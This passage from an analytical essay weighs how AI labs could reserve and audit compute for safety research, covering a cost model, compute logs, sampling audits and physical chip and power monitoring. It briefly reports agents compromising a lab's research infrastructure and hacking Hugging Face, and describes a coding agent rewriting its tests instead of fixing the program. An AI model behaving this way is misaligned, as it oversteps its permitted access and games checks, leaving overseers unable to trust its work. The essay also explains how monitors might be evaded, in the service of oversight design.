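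Who should give up the compute also depends on how it is split at the start. If capability research has more than about 64 percent, it should give up the compute however much customers could use later, because losing a percentage point slows research less when its share is larger. Gan applies this to Anthropic, which spends at least 73 percent of its compute budget on something other than paying customers, and concludes that research should give up the compute there. That is probably right, but the Tom's Hardware estimate, which leaves out free users, is at least 66 percent, barely above the threshold. Other estimates that Gan cites put research and development at about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and about half of OpenAI's.

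Another important assumption is how quickly extra compute loses its value to customers. In the baseline, service value grows with the square root of customer compute. If it grows with the fourth root instead, the compute should always come from research. Gan notes that short-run demand for AI services suggests the value of extra compute falls quickly, which favors taking compute from research, although customers may respond more to prices in the long run.

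### Choosing a constant share before knowing how safety research works

A lab that promises a fixed share can't know how productive its safety research will be. To test how much this matters, Gan tried 13 versions of the technology. In some, safety research was weaker, or its findings were less useful for stronger models. The regulator had to choose one constant share for all 13, and Gan compared it with the best constant share for each version.

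In the ten versions where safety work didn't advance capabilities, not knowing how effective safety research is added at most 0.28 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Weaker safety research makes every allocation more dangerous, but it hardly changes which feasible allocation is best.

Three versions assume capability spillover, in which a unit of safety compute speeds up capability research as much as a fifth of a unit spent on it directly. Extra safety work then brings better models sooner, which makes up for some of the services customers lose. A regulator who knew this could set a larger safety share. In the main comparison, a regulator who didn't know did up to 5.9 points worse.

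This supports committing to a constant share before the science is clear, but it only compares constant shares with each other. A constant share does almost 7 points worse than the twelve-stage policy, even when the regulator knows exactly how safety research works. Promising a share that starts high and falls on a published schedule would do better in the model, though a company might be tempted to reduce the share ahead of schedule.

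### How much the results depend on assumed risks

The model's central risk figures come from the AI Futures Project, which gave them "for the sake of example". The project supposed that a full-speed takeoff has a 75 percent chance of ending in an AI takeover, and that rules limiting each company's assessed risk could reduce this to about 40 percent. Gan treats the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be to lower the risk that much.

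The model assumes a large benefit from time spent learning and calculates what follows, so it doesn't provide evidence that safety research works. If the same pause reduced the risk only to 50 percent, the twelve-stage policy would end at 58 percent instead of 51. If it reduced the risk to 30 percent, the policy would end at 43 percent.

The outcome is worse still if safety research is a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers are unchanged. The chance of catastrophe is then 97.9 percent at full speed, and reserving a constant share of about 14.5 percent for safety lowers it only to 96.8 percent.

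The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps because a very capable AI still under control can help align its successors. If the state risk instead continues afterwards and declines only as safety knowledge grows, the same share leaves a 99.3 percent chance of catastrophe. These extreme figures aren't forecasts either, but the benefit of moving compute could be much smaller than in the headline result.

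Changing the power *ε* mainly affects who should give up the compute. If the pace of research were proportional to compute (*ε* = 1), moving 10 percentage points of compute out of research would slow it by 20 percent instead of 11. If *ε* were 0.3, research would slow by only 6.5 percent. The compute should come from research if *ε* is 0.3 and from customers if it is 1, regardless of what customers can use afterwards.

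The model includes only one lab. It represents rivals only as a 12-month limit on delay, so they can't respond to the lab's choices. Gan's comparison is still useful for seeing what an argument about funding depends on, but its percentages shouldn't be used to set the size of a safety budget.

### What OpenAI's researchers did when Astra was restricted

OpenAI has published some evidence of where compute goes when a company restricts one use of it. On July 20, 2026, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training after finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to a more secure environment.

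On August 7, OpenAI added restrictions for its Astra models because they might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent over the following week. Allocation to other model classes rose 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop.

A 17.2 percent rise in the other models' compute replaced 85 percent of Astra's loss, so by a rough calculation those models started with almost three times as much compute as Astra.

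| Model class | Before the restrictions | The week after |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 25 | 10 |
| Other models | 75 | 87 |
| Total | 100 | About 98 |

Researchers told OpenAI that they had found other uses for chips they could no longer use with Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concludes that the compute went to other work rather than sitting idle. That is fair, but the data cover only one week and only the reinforcement-learning jobs OpenAI analyzed.

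Between July 20 and August 6, most of Astra's compute went to testing new safety and security measures. Some of the chips reassigned from Astra may therefore have gone from safety tests to capability research, or from one kind of safety work to another, so the change may not just reflect capability researchers switching to a different model.

Still, the episode suggests that restricting a model is an unreliable way to fund alignment research. Researchers will use the freed chips for whatever they were already waiting to do, unless the company also decides where those chips go. OpenAI draws a similar lesson, writing that discussions about pacing should cover how best to use the compute that new controls affect.

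The quick shift also shows that chips can move easily between research projects. It is much weaker evidence about whether chips used for training can serve customers, the question that matters most in Gan's comparison.

### Lost revenue

Compute used to serve customers can bring in far more revenue than it costs. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.3 billion. If revenue fell in proportion to customer compute, moving 5 percentage points of the company's total compute from customers to safety would have cost it about $3 billion over those six months. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because the company could drop its least profitable work first and raise prices for the rest.

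Anthropic also faces an estimated average bill of $103 billion a year for its five biggest compute deals, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, the company could struggle to pay for its commitments if demand for its products is close to saturation.

This makes capability research look easier to cut, but weaker models lose revenue too. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* argues that more capable models expand what customers can afford to do, such as fixing a process that used to take too much specialist time. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* partly attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to customers disliking several of its models while being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's revenue still grew by nearly half in those three months, so the slowdown is evidence that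 model quality affects sales, but not that a short delay would ruin a lab.

If a lab starts with 65 percent of its compute in capability research, moving 5 percentage points to safety would delay the end of Gan's takeoff period by only about two weeks. Labs have accepted longer delays. Amodei writes, in a passage thezvi quotes, that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes does this but says that at other times it doesn't.

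Gan argues that Anthropic must value its research chips at more than the revenue they would earn, because it turns away paying customers to keep them. Part of that value is staying ahead of rivals, which benefits Anthropic much more than the public. Gan concludes that a regulator who also cared about catastrophe risk would take the compute from research before rationing customers any further.

### Rivals catching up

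A lab that slows its research alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. thezvi reads Anthropic's share prospectus as claiming that its business would lose to rivals without recursive self-improvement, and that it would not slow frontier development on its own. A month later, though, Anthropic announced its 14-day rule and six-week training delay.

How serious the problem is depends on the rival. The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China in raw capabilities by about four to eight months. In Gan's baseline, moving 10 percentage points of compute out of capability research delays progress by 1.3 months, so a safety floor of that size wouldn't erase the lead. But the leading US labs are close enough that 1.3 months could change which of them is ahead, which is a good reason to apply the same floor to all of them.

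The project also points out that racing doesn't protect a lead if a rival can steal the result. US labs can't yet keep out a major state's hackers, so China might obtain superhuman AI soon after an American lab built it. Slowing down while improving security could even leave the US further ahead. If Chinese dominance did become imminent, American labs could speed up again, but they would have to recognise the danger in time and would still be without the research they hadn't done while moving slowly.

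Governments may not accept a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Taking the compute from customers mostly avoids this objection, because capability research continues at the same speed. The lost revenue may still reduce how many chips a lab can buy, but that would take longer.

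### Delayed benefits

Every delay also postpones the benefits of stronger models. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, yet Amodei still argues that labs must slow capability research so their work on preventing risks can keep up.

A simple calculation helps explain this position. A person who would enjoy the benefits of advanced AI for 30 years would lose about 0.4 percent of them to a 1.3-month delay. A catastrophe would take away all of them, so the delay is worth accepting if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.4 percentage points. But someone who would die during the delay would lose all the benefits. The result also depends on the safety research working. If it doesn't, people lose that time without any reduction in risk.

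Some of the benefits don't depend on stronger models, because hospitals, schools and businesses could do more with existing models if they had more compute. The pacing plans of the AI Futures Project and of Dean and Larsen therefore take compute from capability research and give much of it to customers. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* also includes this option. Under these plans, customers wait longer for the next model but get more use out of the current one.

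### Needing strong models for defence and alignment

The hardest objection to answer is that capability research may help with safety. Stronger models could find weaknesses in software before attackers do, defend infrastructure against dangerous AI agents, or do alignment research. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, and its research organisation already uses 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work. If the next model makes every safety researcher much more productive, slowing its development also slows safety research.

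OpenAI itself qualifies the argument, writing that it can't assume safety will keep pace with capabilities and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the same day that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

The AI Futures Project prefers a late slowdown partly because stronger models could help with alignment research. That prospect is a much weaker reason to keep alignment research short of compute in the meantime, because researchers need tests and monitoring methods before they can trust a stronger model's help.

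Gan's model may understate the objection, though. It assumes that better models make capability research ten times as fast for the same compute by the end of the period, while its baseline gives safety research no such boost. A safety share that rises relative to the customers' share would be better than one that falls only if safety research became more than about three times as productive by the end, and even that might not be enough.

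Nobody has measured how much safety research benefits from stronger models. Stronger models may speed up capability research more than alignment research until labs can correct failures like GPT-6 Astra's underperformance on safety tasks.

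## Checking a reported share from company records

A company's systems assign jobs to chips, so the company already holds most of the evidence about how much compute its alignment researchers get. The AI Futures Project wants companies to turn this evidence into regular reports that an independent auditor checks. It calls these reports verified compute allocation disclosures. Lifland made the general case for them on November 10, 2026, and Dean and Larsen published a step-by-step procedure a week later.

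The procedure separates capability work from all other research, so a company that had promised a share of its compute to alignment research would need another label to identify alignment work.

### What the company logs

Each company would keep a database of all the compute it uses. Every entry would list the chip type, the GPU-hours and the time window, along with other fields that depend on the kind of job.

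| Kind of job | Who ran it | What it worked on | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets | Jobs and agents it started, and any agent that started it |
| Customer inference | The customer's key or login | Model, number of tokens and, if the company may store it, the transcript | Whether it feeds into training |
| In-house inference | The key used for access | The same | Whether it feeds into training, and any AI research jobs it launched |
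| Monitoring | The job's owner | The same | The jobs it monitors |

The links let a reviewer follow work from one job to the next. If an AI agent launches a training run, the run's entry lists the agent. The links also let an auditor check entries against each other. In Dean and Larsen's sample database, a misuse monitor has processed 41 million tokens, the same number as in one of the customer entries. If a monitor's entry linked to a customer job with half as many tokens, the auditor would have reason to ask why.

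The company then converts all the hours to a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent. It uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capability work and other work.

The auditor also has to estimate idle time, because an idle machine may leave no entry in the log. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s, which could supply 33.6 million GPU-hours in two weeks. If the log accounts for 31.2 million, the missing 2.4 million, about 7 percent, should be idle time. But an unlogged job would leave the same gap, so the auditor would want other evidence, such as repair records or the dates when new racks went into service.

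### One ambiguous job

One invented entry in Dean and Larsen's database is a research job that runs a script called "evals.py" on data called "rl-envs-v2". The script's name suggests a test of a model's behaviour, while the data's name suggests reinforcement learning, which companies use to make models more capable.

Suppose the job tests whether a coding agent rewrites its tests instead of fixing the program. It uses 10,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, at a company whose fleet equals 100,000 H100s. If the company counts a GB200 as 2.5 H100s, the job used 25,000 H100-equivalent hours, or 0.07 percent of the two-week total.

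An AI classifier reads the job's code and labels it non-capability work because it only measures cheating. A human reviewer follows the links and finds that the job started a second one, which repaired the faulty coding tasks and trained the model on them. The model now cheats less and writes better code. Under Dean and Larsen's strict rule, the second job is clearly capability work. The first job is harder to classify, because it improved nothing by itself but made the training possible. The company keeps the non-capability label and lists the case as doubtful in its report.

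The auditor then reads the code, talks to the researcher and decides that the test and the training were a single project. If non-capability research counted for 4 percent of the company's compute before this decision, as in Dean and Larsen's hypothetical lab, it now counts for 3.93 percent.

That change is too small to matter, but the auditor would have to treat similar jobs the same way. If they made up 30 percent of the category, the share would fall from 4 to 2.8 percent. Better logs let an auditor apply one line consistently, but they don't show where the line should be. Publishing decisions like this one would let outsiders disagree with where it was drawn.

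### Honest mistakes in a small category

Even careful reviewers would tend to overstate a small safety share. The invented lab uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 4 percent for other research. Suppose reviewers correctly label 97 percent of the compute in each category. They would count 1.9 percentage points of capability research as other research, but only 0.1 points of other research as capability research. The company would then report 5.8 percent instead of 4, and a third of the reported figure would be capability work.

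The reported share in this example is too high because reviewers have 16 times as much capability compute to mislabel, not because they are biased. A second review of everything labelled non-capability would fix most of the problem. If it caught nine-tenths of the wrongly included compute, the reported share would fall to about 4.1 percent. This would take fairly little work, since reviewers would recheck less than 6 percent of the company's compute.

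AI companies already use automated checks to reduce how much people need to read. Infobae reports that one of Anthropic's monitors flags one or two of every thousand agent records for later analysis. But classifying research is probably harder than spotting suspicious behaviour, because a reviewer may have to predict what other teams will do with a result.

### A random sample of 30 projects

The published report would include the estimated allocation, the method, the chip conversion rates, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimate of the error rate. Dean and Larsen also want it to describe a random sample of, say, 30 non-capability projects. Outside researchers could use the descriptions to judge the company's labels.

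A project's chance of selection would be proportional to the compute it used. A category might contain 1,000 projects, one of which uses a tenth of the compute and is really capability work. A sample of 30 would include that project about 96 percent of the time with selection by compute, but only 3 percent of the time if every project had the same chance. Any one small project would rarely be selected, but it would have little effect on the share.

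The same calculation works if the mislabelled compute is spread over many projects. If a fraction *m* of the category's compute has the wrong label, the chance that 30 independent draws include at least one mislabelled project is

1 − (1 − *m*)³⁰.

| Mislabelled part of the category | Chance that the sample includes some | Chance that readers notice, if they recognise half of the cases |
|---|---|---|
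| 20% | 99.9% | 96% |
| 10% | 96% | 79% |
| 5% | 79% | 53% |
| 2% | 45% | 26% |
| 1% | 26% | 14% |

The last column matters because the company would presumably write the descriptions. A sentence about "improving the reliability of coding agents" could describe either kind of research. The ambiguous job above would have a 43 percent chance of being sampled, but readers might notice nothing odd unless its description mentioned the training that followed.

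A sample of 30 projects can reveal a serious labelling problem but gives only a rough estimate of its size. If 10 percent of the compute had the wrong label, the sample would contain three mislabelled projects on average, though it could easily contain one or five. Finding three would be consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 2 to 27 percent. Finding none would be good evidence that the figure was below about 10 percent, provided that readers could recognise a mislabelled project. Measuring a 10 percent rate to within 3 percentage points would take a sample of nearly 400 projects.

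Frequent reports would help. With a new sample every two weeks, a company would publish 780 descriptions a year, and these would almost certainly include some mislabelled compute at some point, even if only 1 percent of the total were mislabelled. However, large projects that run for months would appear repeatedly, and a description that fooled readers in March would probably fool them in April too. The auditor should also draw the sample, and only after the company has fixed its list of projects and labels.

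Inspectors could instead start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are capability research, as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests. This would be a good way to find a forbidden training run, but inspectors who checked only the largest jobs would learn nothing about the smaller ones, which could together use a lot of compute. An auditor could review every job above a certain size and a sample of the rest.

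### Errors outside the sample

The sample covers only compute that the company has logged and labelled as non-capability research. Lifland notes that the auditor must check that the visible compute follows the claimed allocation and also make sure that the company isn't using more compute somewhere else.

Dean and Larsen are particularly worried about misclassified capability work and compute from outside the company, one source of error for each task. Both can occur without anyone lying, because teams whose managers have a target to meet may describe borderline projects in whatever way helps, or get work done on outside machines that nobody thought to include. The proposal would therefore have the company state explicitly in each report that it isn't doing either.

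Executives could still deceive the auditor, and employees could hide work from the executives. Dean and Larsen expect the reports to prompt a lot of checking inside companies, because a chief executive and board would want to be sure the reports were accurate. That seems likely if a false report carries a real penalty, but much less likely if the company merely posts the report on its website.

### What an error of 6 percent would mean

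Dean and Larsen don't think the basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even with that incentive. The system is only a proposal, so their estimate could be well off.

The importance of the 6 percent also depends on what it is a percentage of. If it is 6 percent of the reported figure, it is trivial, since a reported share of 10 percent would mean a true share of at least 9.4 percent. It would be more worrying if it were 6 percent of all the company's compute. The table shows the worst cases for a company that reports exactly the safety share it promised.

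| Promised and reported share | True share if the company left out compute equal to 6% of its reported total | True share if 6 points of "safety" compute were really something else |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 10% | 9.4% | 4% |
| 25% | 23.6% | 19% |

Compute missing from the total barely changes a safety share. If a company reports using 10 of 100 units for safety work, but really used 106 in total, safety still got 9.4 percent. Mislabelled compute can distort the share much more, and could account for the whole of a 5 percent promise. It could also account for all of Anthropic's reported safety share, which converts to roughly 4.4 percent of its total compute.

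But an error that large inside the safety category would be easy to find, because if 6 of a company's 10 percentage points were mislabelled, about 18 of the 30 sampled projects would be wrong. An auditor checking a minimum share can concentrate on the compute the company wants credit for, and refuse to count any job the company can't explain. If a careful reading of all 30 projects turned up no mistakes, the auditor could be fairly confident that at least nine-tenths of the category was genuine. Even if the company had also left out compute equal to 6 percent of its reported total, a reported 10 percent would still mean a true share of about 8.5 percent or more, and a reported 5 percent would mean about 4.2 percent or more.

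A cap on capability research is harder to check, because the auditor has to look for capability work everywhere else. With a 15 percent cap and a 6-point error, capability research could actually take 21 percent of the company's compute, 40 percent more than the cap allows. That would still be far below the 66 percent that Dean and Larsen's hypothetical lab starts with, so the procedure could verify a large slowdown but not a small one.

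The incentive to cheat would also be weaker under a modest safety floor. In Gan's model, moving 5 percentage points from a large capability budget to safety delays a lab by only about two weeks. A company has less reason to risk a scandal to avoid that delay than to avoid the year's delay that Dean and Larsen's cap is supposed to cause. The basic procedure might therefore be good enough to check a promise of 10 percent, even if it isn't good enough to check a slowdown.

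### Data that the company may not keep

Some customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the AI company doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. Dean and Larsen's log would still record the account, model, chips and number of tokens for these jobs. An auditor could see how much compute the customer used but not what the customer did with it.

This is a minor problem for a share of all compute, because the auditor only needs to count the hours. It matters more for a share of research compute. If the invented lab reported 10 points of its own capability work as customer use, safety research would appear to take 6.9 percent of research compute instead of 5.9. The auditor would need a way to confirm that the accounts belonged to real outside customers without reading what they wrote.

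AI could do some of the reading. The AI Futures Project points out that an AI auditor can be especially useful for protecting privacy, because people can shut it down and wipe its memory afterwards. It could read a conversation while the job was running, report only whether the work looked like AI research, and keep nothing. Customers might still object to another system reading their data, and a human auditor who later doubted the AI's answer would have no transcript to check.

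### Trade secrets

The auditor would see the code and datasets behind a company's research, which rivals would like to have. Published descriptions carry a smaller risk, but thirty short summaries every two weeks could still show competitors which safety problems a lab was working on and how much it was spending on them.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months under terms that deal with part of this problem. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally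 confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

Apollo is studying whether models might secretly work against their developers and won't be checking compute shares, but similar terms would suit a compute audit. The auditor should also read all 30 descriptions in full and state whether it agrees with the labels on any the company withholds from the public. If the company withheld five, readers couldn't check a sixth of the sample, and the company might have chosen the five most doubtful projects.

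A more technical option would reduce how much the two sides must trust each other. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a sealed computing environment that analyzes the evidence and releases only a disclosure in an agreed format. The company relies on it to reveal nothing else, and the auditor relies on it for an accurate result. This could protect secrets well when the question has a definite answer, such as how many chip-hours a job used. It would help less with the ambiguous job above, where the auditor needed to talk to the researcher.

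### Cost

Audits of large labs could be expensive but still cost very little compared with the compute they check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used $400,000 worth of AI tokens, which OpenAI paid for. A routine compute audit might need more or less, but at that price, 26 audits a year would use about $10 million in tokens, before staff costs. Anthropic spent roughly $9 billion or more on compute in the first half of 2026, so this would be less than 0.1 percent of its yearly compute bill.

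For a company that spends $100 million a year on compute, the same audits would take a tenth of the budget. That is a good reason to begin with the largest labs, or to audit smaller ones less often.

Fist and colleagues think policies adopted now should impose little burden, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks of automated AI research never appear. Keeping compute logs comes close to meeting that test, because a company with hundreds of thousands of scarce chips needs to track how they are used anyway. The extra work would mostly be classifying the jobs and answering the auditor's questions.

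Who pays for the audit may be a bigger problem than how much it costs. An auditor that depends on the company for its fees and for the computing credits it needs to do the work has a reason to avoid arguing over a borderline label.

### How accountants handled a contested judgement at Meta

Financial auditors already check company decisions that depend on private documents and disputed categories. In one recent case, Meta had to decide whether its balance sheet should include the assets and debts of the separate venture that owns its AI data centre project in Louisiana. The answer depended on who had the power to direct the activities that most affect the venture's financial performance.

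Investors couldn't check Meta's answer because the contracts weren't public, but Meta's auditor, EY, could read them. EY described the issue in a critical audit matter, a note in which an auditor explains an especially difficult part of its work. An advisory group to the US audit regulator chose EY's note from 14 nominations as one of the three most useful of 2025.

One of them was the accounting researcher Usvyatsky (2026), in *What Makes a Critical Audit Matter Useful to Investors?*. She praised EY for addressing a specific judgement, when many such notes repeat the same generic language every year. But she noted that EY gave no detail about the venture's structure, so investors still don't know which decisions Meta and its financial partners each control. They learned that a qualified outsider had examined the question, but they weren't told enough to answer it themselves.

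A compute auditor could write the same kind of note about its hardest classification. It could explain that the company counted tests of cheating as safety work even when other teams used the results for training, that these jobs made up 30 percent of the category, and that the reported share would fall from 4 to 2.8 percent without them. Readers who preferred the stricter rule could then use the lower figure, and the company wouldn't have to publish any code.

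Compute audits lack an established test like the accounting one EY had, which was itself hard to apply to this venture. Capability work has no agreed definition, so two competent auditors could review the same jobs and report quite different shares.

### Objections to the proposal

Dean and Larsen write that they published quickly because the situation was urgent, and that they are "not very confident in any given detail". This is a reason for companies to test the procedure before a law or an agreement between labs depends on it. In a pilot, two teams could separately classify the same month of jobs to measure how often they disagree.

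A reader of the AI Futures Project's August proposal, which also relied on auditors inside the labs, raised a more basic objection. The reader pointed out that METR's employee-level access at Anthropic is voluntary and that the company can withdraw it. A company could cooperate as long as the findings did it no harm, then restrict access when an audit was about to constrain its training. Another reader contrasted this with banking, where examiners have a legal right to enter.

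The objection is serious for a voluntary promise, though a company that suddenly shut out its auditor would at least do so in public. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, which would make it harder to remove one quietly.

Even with legal access to the records, an auditor could miss compute that was never recorded. The auditor can compare the log with invoices, leases and the company's list of machines, but the company supplies most of those documents too. The auditor needs some evidence about the chips from outside the company to be confident that the total is complete.

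## Checking chips and data centres from outside

A company can leave a job out of its log, but the job still uses chips and electricity. Outsiders can count the chips, measure the electricity and sometimes tell training from inference. Researchers developed most of these methods for export controls and treaties, where a government might try hard to cheat. A method too weak for a treaty could still help audit a modest safety floor.

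### Counting the chips

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) review ten checks that the US could introduce within about a year. They rate on-site inspection as established and highly effective. Inspectors compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the owner's inventory. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that smugglers had deceived inspectors, so Avellar and Grunewald also want inspectors to look for tampering and test that the machines work. Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake.

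A newer method checks a chip's location remotely. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, then times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres from the server. Engineers have built a rough version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. The method works only once the chip is installed and online.

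Location checks help export inspectors find out whether chips have left the place where they should be. A compute auditor worries more about chips that the company uses but hasn't declared. Visiting the declared sites won't reveal those chips, but records from chip sellers and cloud providers might. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners, which would make these records easier to compare, though it would also have to cover rented chips.

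Independent estimates could reveal a large gap between a company's reported and actual compute, but they could miss a smaller one. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. A company at the top of that range could leave out a third of its compute and still report a total within the range. If it reported a safety share of 10 percent, the actual share would be 6.7 percent.

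### What cloud providers can see

Cloud providers have much better figures for the chips they rent out, because they bill for them. A customer that rents 10,000 chips for two weeks can use at most 3.36 million GPU-hours.

Cloud providers can often tell what kind of work a large customer is doing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a frontier training run keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, and that these chips exchange data in regular patterns but communicate little with the internet. In interviews, six providers said they often collect this kind of usage data to improve their services.

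Classifiers trained on similar data had reached 95 percent accuracy at distinguishing AI jobs, but mostly on jobs that researchers had run themselves. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each error could lead to a false report to a regulator. A few errors matter less when checking a compute share, because an auditor could ask the company about any doubtful job.

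A single provider might not have records of all the compute a lab uses. Anthropic uses Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, according to Tom's Hardware, and also rents capacity from SpaceX. An auditor would have to add up several providers' figures. The main provider for Google's AI lab is Google itself, so the provider's records aren't independent evidence.

### Counters inside the chips

Nvidia chips have built-in counters for things like memory use, temperature and how busy the processor is. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these counters once a second and identified training with about 98 percent accuracy. Reading the counters doesn't slow the chip measurably or require access to code, model weights or training data. A more detailed profiling tool adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to a job's running time, which makes it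 too slow for continuous monitoring.

A company could use the standard counters today to check its own logs. But an auditor who doesn't trust the company can't rely on the readings, because the company controls the software that produces them, and tamper-resistant counters don't exist yet.

### Measuring power

A power meter can sit outside the machines, where the company's software can't change its readings. It can easily show whether a large group of chips is running. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on this being easy to check. If inspectors can't verify what chips are doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off.

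It is much harder to work out how much computing the chips have done. Roughly,

energy used = operations × energy per operation + overhead.

The meter measures only the total energy, which includes overhead such as cooling and idle power. The energy per operation also varies with the type of calculation, the data and the chip's voltage.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured these variations on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* They then calculated the largest amount of hidden computing that a power record couldn't rule out, as a fraction of the machine's capacity for the declared kind of arithmetic. In the worst case it was 1.16, so more work than the machine could do in that format could go undetected from power readings alone. With the largest set of extra checks they considered, including re-running the declared work, it fell to 0.059. Both figures assume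 that the meter is perfect and that the declared work ran.

This weakness matters less for a safety share than for a treaty that limits operations. If a company measures its share in chip-hours and has declared every chip, hidden work can't increase the total. But it can still make the log wrong, for example if a chip logged as idle is training a model.

### Kimpson's experiment

The pattern of a chip's power use contains more information than the total. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second traces from a single H200. Their classifier told training from inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it hadn't seen.

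Until recently, such classifiers had a weak record against deliberate cheating. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, noted that earlier successes involved operators who weren't trying to hide anything. Gargiulo and Kulp tested disguised training and caught at least 99 percent of it for three of four disguises. But a classifier that learns from examples of cheating may still miss a kind that its designers didn't anticipate.

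In November 2026, Kimpson tested a method that needs no examples of cheating (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*). The company declares what a chip will do, the inspector records the chip's current while it does that work, and a statistical model learns the pattern in those recordings. The monitor then flags any current that doesn't fit the pattern.

Kimpson clamped a current probe to a power cable of one H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. The declared work was inference and idling. The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it detected all 188 hidden training episodes on the test day, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

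The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It raised none in the remaining half hour or so of inference, though with so little data the true rate during inference could be as high as about six an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would be too many for a large site. With a separate monitor on each of 100,000 chips, inspectors would get about 11,000 alarms an hour. They could instead monitor a small random sample of chips.

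The method also depends on good reference recordings. When Kimpson left idling out, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle, so an inspector would notice the mistake. If the recordings contain training, the monitor may classify hidden training as normal and still raise no alarms on declared work, so the absence of alarms isn't evidence that a company is honest.

Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several days and regularly test the monitor with work it should flag. The tests should closely resemble the declared work, because a damaged monitor may still catch obvious training. When the reference recordings came from a single day, the monitor flagged 29 percent of ordinary inference on other days.

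### From one chip to a data centre

Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters and ran on one chip, while a frontier model may train on tens of thousands of chips. The probe took almost 200,000 readings a second from a single chip. A practical meter for a rack or a whole building might take about ten readings a second, and would measure the combined power draw of all the equipment connected to it.

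Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied how to detect AI training from a data centre's power use. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96 percent of runs from five minutes of data, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

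However, the data centre was simulated, and the researchers had no measurements from a real one. They warn that other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger the detector. The main training run accounted for 90 percent of the simulated site's peak AI power. Many alignment experiments are far smaller and could go undetected among the other jobs.

### Why the purpose stays hidden

Suppose a lab trains the same model twice, each time on 1,000 chips for a day. The first run uses examples of honest answers and the second uses examples of difficult programming. If the examples are equally long and the training method is the same, the chips do the same sequence of calculations on different numbers. Nobody appears to have tested whether two such runs could be told apart with a meter, but there is little reason to expect that they could.

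Kimpson's results support this. The monitor flagged every window of a run that discarded all its updates and left the model unchanged, just as it flagged ordinary training, so it could not show whether a model was learning anything, let alone learning to be honest.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that even an inspector standing beside a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Heim and colleagues found that, without seeing a customer's code or data, cloud providers couldn't identify the training data or confirm that the customer had run a particular safety test.

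If a lab reports that alignment training takes 10 percent of its chip-hours and capability training takes 50, physical evidence might confirm that training takes about 60 percent in total. The same evidence would fit just as well if alignment training took 1 percent and capability training took 59.

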